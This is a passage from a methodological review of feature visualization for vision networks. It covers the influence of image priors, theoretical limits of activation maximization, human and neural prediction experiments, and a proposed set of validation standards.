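Nobody had optimized the generated images to activate a unit, so the generator alone can make activations differ from those for photographs. For example, if the images that Carnemolla and colleagues made by searching over prompts scored 0.6, and images generated from the class name alone also scored 0.6, there would be no reason to attribute the shortfall from 1 to the search.

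### Pictures that pass

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran a version of the check on a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. Leaving out the random crops and added noise, the search maximizes

s(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the list of activations in a fairly early layer. The penalty keeps these activations close to those for the photograph. The experiment used 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, all of which Inception-V1 had classified correctly, and five values of λ from 0 to 10.

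With a suitable λ, the new images resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another, on a measure averaged over the whole network. The comparison left out each image's own starting photograph because including it would have inflated the result. The paper calls these images "super-natural".

Images can score above 1 by exaggerating what a class has in common, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that they are more natural than photographs. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern that the whole class shares, and the rest is independent. Two photographs will then have a correlation of 0.25, while an image containing only the shared pattern will have a correlation of 0.5 with each photograph.

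The method also makes a good score easy to get. A photograph that the search didn't change would score about 1, and the penalty directly preserves some of the activations that the check compares. When the researchers randomized the weights of more and more layers, the search eventually left the photograph unchanged. By the substitution test, the naturalness of the result comes mostly from the photograph, and the unit accounts only for the changes.

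Comparing values of λ is more informative. With λ at 0, the search started from the same photographs, but the network came to process the images less like natural photographs and more like ordinary visualizations. Starting from a photograph was therefore not enough, and a stronger prior helped. However, a larger λ usually also limits how far the activation rises, so less extreme activations could explain part of the improvement. Comparing the images at equal activation would separate this effect from that of the prior.

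*Feature Accentuation* compared MACO with a Fourier parameterization only by eye. The closest measurements for MACO and VITAL come from Görgün and colleagues, who plotted the activations for visualizations and photographs of five dog breeds in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. The images from Olah's method clustered at one point, away from all the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breeds. The plot covers only one layer, near the end of the network, and a good result would be more convincing in layers that VITAL's matching objective left out.

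Passing the check also doesn't show that a visualization identifies what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The check covers one network and a few methods. Geirhos and colleagues also asked what any method based on maximization could guarantee. They assume an analyst knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and both activations. The analyst can then use any rule to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

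Always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation requires no pictures and is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no rule based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

For example, two units might each take as input the brightness x of a single pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Unit A computes x⁴, and unit B computes 1 − (1 − x)⁴.

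| Brightness | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units respond least to black and most to white, so they have the same visualizations, but they differ at every brightness in between. Unit A responds strongly only to a nearly white pixel, while unit B responds strongly to almost anything that isn't dark. A rule based only on the extremes must make the same prediction for both units at mid-grey, so it can't determine whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and it will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them. Replacing the exponent 4 with a larger one brings this minimum error as close to 0.5 as we like.

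Knowing more about the unit sometimes helps:

| What the analyst knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained neural network | Nothing better than guessing halfway |
| It is made of linear pieces, or always moves in one direction as pixels get brighter | Nothing better than guessing halfway |
| It is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
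| Its activation can't change faster than a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No accurate prediction in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant, or always gives the same output | Exact prediction |

In the single-pixel example, suppose the activation rises from 0 at black to 1 at white. If it can't change faster than 1 per unit of brightness, it has to follow a straight line. With a limit of 1.5, the activation at mid-grey can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and with a limit of 2, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an image can greatly change an ordinary classifier's output, so a realistic limit for such a classifier would usually be too high to help.

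The extremes of a weighted sum of several inputs show the sign of each weight but not its size, because the search pushes every pixel as far as it can go. For example, 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both reach 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both reach 0 when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first sum gives 0.9 and the second sum gives 0.1.

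### Do the guarantees matter for trained networks?

These results may describe a worst case that is rare in trained networks, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Such units can also disagree on many inputs. Units A and B, for example, differ by more than 0.5 over about two thirds of the brightness range. Nobody knows how often training produces pairs of units like this, and Geirhos and colleagues leave the question open.

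They also argue that a person who predicts some units well from their extremes must do badly on other possible units, and can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. This is true across all possible functions, but training doesn't produce all functions equally often. People predict some responses from visualizations better than chance, which would make sense if trained units tend to be predictable. An analyst can also test a prediction rule on photographs whose activations are known, without a guarantee that the rule works for every function.

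The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found limited support for this in 84 units of Inception-V1. They started activation maximization from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The correlation weakened when they measured turning over the whole search, and another measure of how straight the path was showed no relationship with interpretability. They call this evidence preliminary.

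### Whether a prior fills the gap

The theorems assume a search without a regularizer, and adding one can make the picture more informative. If an analyst subtracts a penalty equal to the sum of the pixels' squared distances from mid-grey, the two weighted sums that shared their extremes have different pictures. The best pixel values are 0.95 and 0.45 for one unit, and 0.55 and 0.05 for the other. An analyst who knows the penalty and that the units are linear can work out the weights exactly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make prediction possible for functions of this kind.

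The penalty also makes the single-pixel units' pictures differ. Unit A's picture stays white, but unit B's becomes grey, with a brightness of 0.61, because further brightness would increase the penalty more than the activation.

The extra information comes from the gradient. If the search stops at a peak where no pixel has reached its limit, then

∇s(x) = λ∇R(x)

The analyst can calculate the right side of the equation from the finished picture and the penalty formula, and so learn how the unit's activation changes near that image. For a linear unit, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient and the activation at the peak are enough to predict every response. For a deep network, the gradient at one image may be of little use in predicting the response to another.

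A prior over images therefore can't fully replace knowledge about the unit. Assuming that photographs are smooth affects which image the search finds, but two units could still behave alike near that image and differently on other smooth images. Training a network so that its outputs change slowly would restrict the units themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest stronger assumptions of this sort as one way forward.

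### Reading pictures beside photographs

Another reply is that researchers should combine visualizations with other methods. Olah and colleagues recommended this, and Geirhos and colleagues agree. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, visualized directions for concepts such as "horse" and "boat", compared the results with the dataset images that best represented each direction, and found the two consistent.

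Photographs that strongly activate a unit avoid the problem the check found, because the network processes them as photographs. But the theorems still apply to a few top photographs. Two units can have the same five or ten highest-activating inputs and still respond differently to others, so agreement between a visualization and the top photographs may only confirm how the unit behaves near its maximum.

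Photographs with moderate activations are more useful here. We could distinguish unit A from unit B with a single photograph of a mid-grey pixel, whereas even a hundred photographs of a white pixel would add nothing to the visualization.

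## Do the pictures predict responses? Tests with people and with neurons

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who study the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs, and several teams have tested whether they can. Neuroscientists run a related test when they make an image to excite a particular neuron and then show it to the animal. Synthetic images often excite units and neurons more strongly than photographs do, but people usually learn no more about a unit from them than from photographs, and often less.

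### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment of this kind on a network's intermediate layers. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly. The references were photographs in some trials and pictures made with Olah's method in others. Participants then picked which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated the channel more, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

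Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom were unfamiliar with these networks.

| References | Correct with synthetic pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
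| Second experiment, one strong | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference pictures, people scored close to chance, so the synthetic pictures carry information about the units. The same procedure made the pictures for every channel, so people could not have worked out which photograph to pick from the effects of the prior alone.

People predict responses better from photographs than from synthetic pictures, so synthesis loses something that helps them, but the unit may not respond to what is lost. Suppose a channel responds to spokes. The photographs that activate it most will mostly show bicycles, and the correct answer will usually show one too, so a participant can match one bicycle to another without noticing the spokes. A synthetic picture of spokes alone would describe the channel more accurately but might help less in the test.

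Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that photographs might have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. They argue that explanations should mainly show how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test people on photographs, but it doesn't show whether those people recognized the feature or its usual surroundings.

### Covering part of a photograph

A later experiment made the surroundings less useful. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel. They placed a square on one copy where it reduced the activation most, and on the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel strongly. If the photograph showed a bicycle, both copies would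 show it, so participants would have to know, for example, that the spokes matter more to the channel than the saddle.

The experiment used 18 channels of Inception-V1 and five groups of 50 people, who saw different references:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

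People without references did better than chance, probably because they could guess that the main object in a photograph matters. Two fixed rules, always keeping the main object visible and always covering the less varied area, each scored 63 per cent. People shown the synthetic pictures scored only about four percentage points higher than these rules.

The photographs no longer had an advantage. This fits the idea that some of their earlier advantage came from context, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. Synthetic pictures had no advantage either, even though their main strength is supposed to be isolating the cause of an activation.

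The task itself may have limited the scores. The blurred photographs directed people to the important patch but didn't help more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more, so some questions may have been hard because the right and wrong squares had similar effects.

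### The same units with another prior

Both experiments used Olah's method, so a different prior might have helped people more. Fel and colleagues tested this with a version of the covering task. They assigned 191 people to see Olah's pictures, MACO's pictures, MACO's pictures with a mask that hides the less important areas, or no pictures. They tested the output units for 19 classes in each of three networks.

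In a pilot, people without pictures were right 83 per cent of the time, because the harmless square often covered only background. So the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which would slightly raise the average scores.

MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no pictures, or by 2.0 with the mask. Olah's pictures multiplied them by about 1.3, which was not a statistically significant improvement. If people were right 60 per cent of the time without pictures, they would be right 79 per cent of the time with MACO's, 75 per cent with MACO's and the mask, and 66 per cent with Olah's.

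The units and test photographs were the same for every group, so the differences came from how the pictures were made. But this doesn't show that MACO represents the units more faithfully. If a picture made for the "broccoli" output is recognizable as broccoli, a participant can pick the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. Seeing the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. A group that saw only the class names would provide a baseline, as do the images that Carnemolla and colleagues generated from class names alone.

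### More networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 people took part. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and newer, larger networks were no easier to predict than Inception-V1. The researchers didn't make synthetic pictures for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method. For every other network, synthetic pictures helped less than photographs.

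Weak activation can't explain this, because the pictures activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset did. The researchers used a penalty that makes a unit's nine pictures differ from one another, and for each unit they set it as high as they could while keeping activation that strong. Tuning the penalty for each unit also reduced the problem that one fixed setting constrains some units more than others.

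Synthetic pictures helped significantly more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. We would expect this if such training reduces the static that a regularizer otherwise has to suppress. Even for the robust network, photographs helped much more than synthetic pictures.

The tests so far used photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographic references and nearly to chance with synthetic pictures.

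The less extreme photographs might activate a unit for a different reason than the most extreme ones do. The researchers looked for a separate peak in the distribution of activations, which might indicate this, but the distribution tapered off smoothly. This is only indirect evidence, since a unit could respond to two different things at overlapping strengths. In either case, the pictures gave people little information about photographs only slightly below the top of the range. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues allow for such failures, and here they occurred in trained networks.

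People also had trouble judging when a synthetic picture had helped them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when the references were photographs, but for two networks at most when they were synthetic pictures.

### What people can work out without the strong references

People choosing between two photographs would be right 50 per cent of the time by guessing, but they can do better by using the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which contain little or no information about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

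They could do this by elimination. If the weak references include corn, a participant can reject the test photograph of corn without knowing what activates the unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found scores of 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the vision transformer. But relative to the new baselines, the strong references helped people more with the vision transformer, which reverses the ranking.

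These baselines apply to photographs. In the synthetic condition, the weak references were also synthetic, and people may have found them less useful for ruling out an answer. A matching control would keep the weak references and replace the strong ones with pictures made for a different unit using the same prior. This is the substitution test scored by predictive accuracy, and it would show how much of the accuracy depends on having pictures made for the right unit.

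An untrained network provides another baseline. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), people saw 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups of photographs matched them. Different participants did this for trained and untrained networks. Success with an untrained network would show that people can match photographs by simple properties, such as brightness or colour, even when the channel has learned nothing.

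Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people click where they expect a feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The main study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, for features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs.

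Confidence was again a poor guide to understanding. People were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, although its click scores were the lowest and their descriptions agreed least with one another.

Participants in these tests saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results can't show what the synthetic picture contributed. Leaving it out for half the participants would test whether it adds anything to the photographs and maps. This matters in practice because an analyst who has a feature visualization can usually look at photographs too. The covering experiment included a similar comparison, and a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures helped no more than either kind alone.

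### Machine judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing every unit in Inception-V1 with people would cost around $25,000, so several teams have tried to replace the participants with a program. An early example, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), used an automatic measure of image similarity, which agreed with people's choices for the early layers of a ResNet-50.

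Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgments. Let m(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of references E. With q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the strong and weak references, the program calculates

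D = [m(q⁺, E⁺) − m(q⁺, E⁻)] − [m(q⁻, E⁺) − m(q⁻, E⁻)]

An S-shaped curve turns D into the probability of a correct choice, and the average over 20 such choices is the unit's score.

The subtraction removes one possible contribution of the prior. Suppose a regularizer gives all synthetic pictures the same soft texture, and q⁺ has a similar texture. If this raises the similarity of q⁺ to E⁺ and E⁻ equally, D stays the same. But the program can still match one bicycle to another, so a high score doesn't show that the references isolate the cause of the activation.

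With photographs as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. The researchers estimated that about 0.82 was the highest correlation they could expect, given the limited number of human answers per unit. They then used the program to pick the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest among those people had not yet seen, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. This supports using the program in place of people for this task. An analyst who wanted to use it to choose between priors would need a similar check on pictures made with each prior, because people and the program may differ in how accurate they are on unnatural images.

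Other recent tests use language models as judges. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches, along with a feature's activation on each patch, and has it write an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to simulate activations. In one example, the patches include grass with an activation of 5 out of 10 and sky with a 6, so the test isn't limited to extreme activations. However, the test can only detect features that the captions describe. If a feature responds to a fine texture that no caption describes, a poor score may be due more to the captions than to the explanation.

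*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a simpler test. A model that can interpret images classifies each neuron as responding to one visual feature or several, based on the 20 photographs that most activate it. The researchers compare the results with those for randomly chosen neurons. This measures how consistent the photographs are, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict a response. The test would be particularly poor for synthetic pictures, since a generator trained only on faces would make the pictures for almost any unit look consistent.

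### Images made for neurons

Researchers can use real neurons to test a picture outside the model that produced it. They usually start by recording a neuron's responses to many photographs and fitting a network to predict those responses. They then use activation maximization to generate an image with a high predicted response, show it to the animal, and record again. If the image exploits a quirk of the network, as an adversarial example does, the neuron will probably respond less than predicted.

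Three studies from 2019 established the approach. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, made images for individual neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. The images drove the neurons more strongly than control stimuli did. Many contained more complex patterns than the Gabor patches that textbooks describe as ideal for this area.

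In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys. Their synthesized images typically drove the recording sites about 40 per cent above the strongest response to the natural images tested.

In *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues studied monkey inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area with many cells that respond to objects and faces. They used an image generator but no model of the neuron. The generator turned a set of codes into images, and the researchers recorded the neuron's response to each image. A genetic algorithm then combined and slightly altered the codes that had drawn the strongest responses to produce the next set. After many rounds, the images often excited the neuron more than the comparison photographs did. Some looked like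 animals or faces, while others didn't resemble any familiar object.

The apparent size of such a gain depends on how many photographs the researchers test. If a neuron's responses to photographs follow a bell curve, the best of 100 photographs will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 will be 3.9. A synthetic image four standard deviations above the mean would far exceed the best of 100 but barely exceed the best of 10,000. The gain therefore shows that the search found an image that produces a stronger response than the photographs tested, but an untested photograph may produce an even stronger one.

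The gain also gives some support for using priors. A network fitted to responses to photographs may predict badly on static, so an unrestricted search could find images that excite only the model. A prior keeps the search closer to photographs, which can make the prediction more likely to hold in the brain. Researchers could measure this benefit by making images for the same neuron with several regularizer strengths and comparing the predicted and recorded responses at each.

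### Images made for regions of the human brain

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the method to human brain scans. They used two hours of film clips to fit a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from about 78,000 features of Inception V3, an image classifier. They then searched for images that maximized the predicted response, with a Fourier parameterization and random transformations but no generator.

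The images for single voxels in an early visual area showed patches of high contrast in the expected places. For example, the images for voxels in the upper part of the left hemisphere's V2 had patches at the lower right, the part of the visual field those voxels respond to. The search used the same prior for every voxel, so the differences in position must come from the fitted model.

Shinkle and Lescroart also tested images made for whole regions in the scanner. In each of two people, four of five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and for one region in the other. They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four other people. Three regions, including the fusiform face area, responded significantly more to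 their own images.

This experiment is a version of the substitution test with measured responses. The prior stayed the same while the target region changed, and the brain responses changed with the target. But Shinkle and Lescroart did not compare the synthesized images with photographs. An ordinary photograph of a face would also excite the face area more than a picture of a street does, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthesized images excite a region more than photographs do.

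The choice of regions also influenced the images. Before each search, the researchers subtracted the average weights of the five regions so that the image would emphasize what distinguished one region from the others. If all five respond to strong contrast, adding contrast to the image raises the search's score much less after the subtraction. The picture for the face area therefore shows how that area differs from the other four, and a different set of regions could have produced a different picture.

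### Driving a response and explaining it

An image can produce a strong response even if some of its visible parts don't matter. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the synthetic pictures activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, but people learned more from the photographs.

Borowski and colleagues also stopped some searches early, when the image activated the channel about as strongly as the best photographs did. These images had very little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so a channel can respond this strongly to an image with little recognizable structure. Such structure may still contribute to the higher activations of the finished pictures, but we can't tell how much from the activations alone.

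In the five-pixel example, the smoothness prior produced a broad hump, (0.64, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.64), as the picture of a unit that reads only the middle pixel. The hump gives the unit an activation of 1, and the activation is still 1 if we set the four outer pixels to zero. An experimenter who recorded only the response to the whole hump would have no reason to suspect that the outer pixels were irrelevant.

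Removing parts of an image can reveal this, but it can also make a part that matters look irrelevant. The unit with weights (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) had the picture (−0.03, −0.04, 0.40, −0.04, −0.03), which gives an activation of 0.88. Setting the two pixels beside the middle one to zero lowers the activation only to 0.80, but making them as bright as the middle pixel lowers it to zero. Removing them changed little because the prior had made them so faint. An experimenter therefore needs to replace parts of the image as well as remove them.

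Experimenters could run the same tests on a neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a synthetic image of a face makes a neuron fire 60 times a second. Covering the mouth lowers the rate to 58, covering the eyes lowers it to 20, and showing the eyes alone gives 55. The eyes would then account for most of the response, and the generator may have added the mouth because its training photographs had mouths below the eyes. Covering a patch can introduce new edges, so the experimenter should also cover patches of the same size elsewhere. Replacing the mouth with other shapes would show whether the neuron is insensitive to that area or just to the mouth's absence.

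### Changing the prior while recording

The experimenter can also test this by changing the generator, without having to decide in advance which parts to cover. The experimenter would run the search twice for the same neuron, using generators trained on different photographs, and compare images that evoke equally strong responses. If one image shows a complete face and the other shows two dark spots on a pale disc, the neuron doesn't need the complete face to respond that strongly. Features that appear in both images are better candidates for what drives the neuron, although the generators may share some biases.

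There is some evidence of this kind for the human face area. Shinkle and Lescroart's images for it contained eyes and mouths, and so did those that Bladon and Bent made with a different model and different restrictions on the search. Neither team used an image generator, so the facial features can't have come from one. They may still partly reflect the models that predict the brain responses, and Bladon and Bent's images have not been tested on people in a scanner.

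Shinkle and Lescroart also changed the prior for their single-voxel images. They started the search from a nearly black image instead of a grey one and adjusted how it represented colour, because this made the results easier to interpret. They leave the effect of these changes on brain responses to future work, but an experimenter could test it directly by showing people both versions in the scanner. If the clearer version excited the voxel no more than the other, there would be no evidence that the added clarity was related to what the voxel responds to.

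## Standards for validating a feature visualization

No single test can rule out that the prior supplied most of what a viewer notices in a picture. The eight steps in the table together cover most of the ways a picture can mislead. Most of the tests already exist, some in other fields. The proposal here is to combine them and to ask for more of them when a claim is stronger.

| Step | Already in the literature | Proposed | When to do it |
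|---|---|---|---|
| State every prior and setting, and show the prior alone | Disclosure, pictures without the unit | Pictures for random sums of pixels | Always |
| Compare with null baselines | Tests on saliency maps and language models | One score for all baselines | Any claim |
| Vary the prior | Comparisons of strengths and kinds | Interpreting only what persists | Any claim |
| Plant known answers | Planted triggers | Planted templates | Any claim, once per method and network |
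| Compare processing with that of photographs | The activation-similarity check | Scoring null pictures too | Claims about photographs or the network's behaviour |
| Predict activations on held-out photographs | Tests with people | Requiring a gain over dataset examples | Claims about photographs or the network's behaviour |
| Remove or alter the feature | Edited images, changed activations | Matching the edit to the claim | Any claim |
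| Use blind raters, a fixed reading and units as the sample | Practice in psychology | Applying it to visualizations | Any claim |

An analyst who wants ideas about a unit needs only the first step. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends a similar workflow for interpretability research in general, also exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. A claim about what most strongly drives a unit requires six of the steps, and a claim about ordinary photographs requires all eight. To claim that the network uses the unit for something, the analyst must also change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output.

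### The prior on its own

The analyst lists everything other than the unit that shaped the picture: penalties and their strengths, the parameterization, random transformations, the starting image, the optimizer and the number of steps. The list also includes the photographs used to train any generator, any later processing, and the rule for choosing which pictures to show. The analyst then runs the procedure without the unit.

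With a generator, this gives ordinary samples, as when Zhou and colleagues set β to zero. With a quadratic penalty, it gives a blank image, which doesn't show what texture the penalty favours. In that case, the analyst can maximize a sum of pixels weighted by white noise w. The result is tCw, so any smoothness in it comes from C.

A validation study should report the share of these pictures in which people find the claimed feature. If that share is about as high as for the unit's own pictures, the prior is enough to explain the feature. A low share is weaker evidence that the feature comes from the unit, because a generator may add the rest of a face only when the unit supplies an eye.

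### Three null baselines

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the untrained-weights test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that influence a network's output. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed, so they couldn't explain anything the network had learned. Maps of the plain gradient did change.

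Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, even though the correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps had by then fallen to about zero.

For a feature visualization, the analyst gives the same architecture random weights and visualizes units in the same layer with the same settings. Two other baselines keep more of the original network:

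| Null baseline | How to make it | What the feature doesn't depend on if it still appears |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Give the architecture random weights | Anything the network learned |
| Random directions | Keep the trained network and visualize random combinations of the layer's channels | The particular unit |
| Shuffled targets | Shuffle the training labels, then retrain the network or refit the direction | A real relationship between images and labels |

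The random-direction control comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which compared the handwritten digits that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions. Both sets seemed meaningful; the digits for one random direction, for example, shared a rounded upper stroke. If a unit's visualization looks no more meaningful than those of random directions, the prior may be responsible, or the trained layer may represent the feature in many directions at once. Repeating the comparison with untrained weights helps to distinguish these explanations.

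For the shuffled-label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. These networks were trained, but they can't have learned how images relate to their correct labels. When the unit being visualized is a direction fitted to labelled examples, the analyst can shuffle the labels and refit only the direction, which takes much less compute than retraining the network.

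Shuffling a unit's recorded activations among images takes even less computation, but it can make the test too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations. Any concept that varied smoothly over space passed a shuffling test, because shuffling destroyed the smoothness. The paper instead required a score above the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

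Each picture needs a score S. A suitable one is the share of blind raters who say that the picture contains the claimed feature. Activation is unsuitable because its scale differs between networks, and realism is unsuitable because a generator makes the null pictures realistic too. The analyst then reports

(S − median of null scores) / (1.4826 × MAD)

This has the form of infoVal, which Brinkman and colleagues developed for classification images. The analyst can also report

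p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as S) / (1 + number of null scores)

As *Dead Salmons* points out, this test is valid for any number of null scores, and 20 are enough for p to fall below 0.05. The test assumes that the analyst chose the unit before seeing its picture. An analyst who picked the most striking of 500 channels has to compare it with the most striking of 500 null units.

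Baselines of this kind have changed conclusions about language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and randomized models. In many settings, short explanations predicted the activations of both sets of features about equally well. But features from randomized models mostly responded to one or a few specific words or word fragments, even in late layers, while features from trained models became less specific in later layers. Scoring features only on clarity can therefore miss what training contributed.

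Trained models sometimes stand out from models with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for 175 concepts each. With random weights, the same search found no concepts in two of the models and 11 in the third.

A change of method can also raise the null scores. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), a new way of reading a model's internal states increased interpretability scores even for randomly generated matrices, so comparing the new scores with the old ones would have exaggerated the improvement. The same could happen with a new image prior, so every prior needs its own null baseline.

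A picture that beats all three baselines depends on the unit and on what the network learned, but the analyst may still have misread it. For the grass unit whose pictures show cows, the incorrect label "cow" would beat every baseline.

### Why an untrained network isn't blank

An untrained convolutional network is already biased towards some images. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) took a generator with random weights and adjusted them to make its output match a single damaged image. The generator fitted natural images much faster than noise, so stopping early gave a cleaned-up picture.

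On a standard set of five photographs enlarged fourfold, this method scored 29.9 decibels for closeness to the originals. Ordinary interpolation scored 28.4, and a network trained on many photographs scored 32.1. The untrained architecture therefore provided about 40 per cent of the trained network's gain over interpolation. Ulyanov and colleagues also used it in place of total variation to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's activations, and the results looked much more natural.

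This is partly because the layers that enlarge the image spread each value over several pixels, so neighbouring pixels vary together whatever the weights are. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) analyses the covariance that a convolutional architecture produces in this way. An architecture therefore has its own covariance, C, as a smoothness penalty does.

The network under study can have a similar effect, even when the search doesn't use a generator. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps for a single layer with one random filter looked like the output of an edge detector. Hopcroft and co-authors (2016) reconstructed better images from an untrained network's activations than from those of a trained network with the same architecture, so a clear picture doesn't require training.

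Visualizations of an untrained network reflect both its architecture and the analyst's prior. If edges appear in visualizations of both the trained and untrained networks, the trained network may still respond to edges, but the visualizations are not evidence that it learned to do so.

### Changing the prior

The analyst repeats the search with at least three strengths of the original prior and at least one prior of another kind, such as a generator trained on different photographs. The pictures should reach the same activation as far as possible, so that differences between them don't simply reflect a weaker response. The analyst reports how often raters find each feature under each prior, and interprets only the features that persist.

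Varying only a prior's strength is not enough to test its influence, because a quadratic penalty distorts a linear unit's visualization in the same way at any strength. When a feature disappears under a different prior, the original prior may have added it, or the new one may prevent it from appearing. Testing the priors on units with known, deliberately planted features can help distinguish these cases.

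### Planting a known answer

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, such as labeling photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Small patches, such as a smiley emoji, and styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, triggered other mistakes. They then used nine methods to make pictures of what activated the wrong labels, and 100 people per method tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

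The choice of prior made a large difference. Visualizations of the same output units were among the most helpful when a small network computed the image's colours, and among the least helpful with a Fourier parameterization. No method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for style triggers. Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark set a new record, but helping people find triggers reliably remained difficult (Casper, Yun and colleagues, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, 2024).

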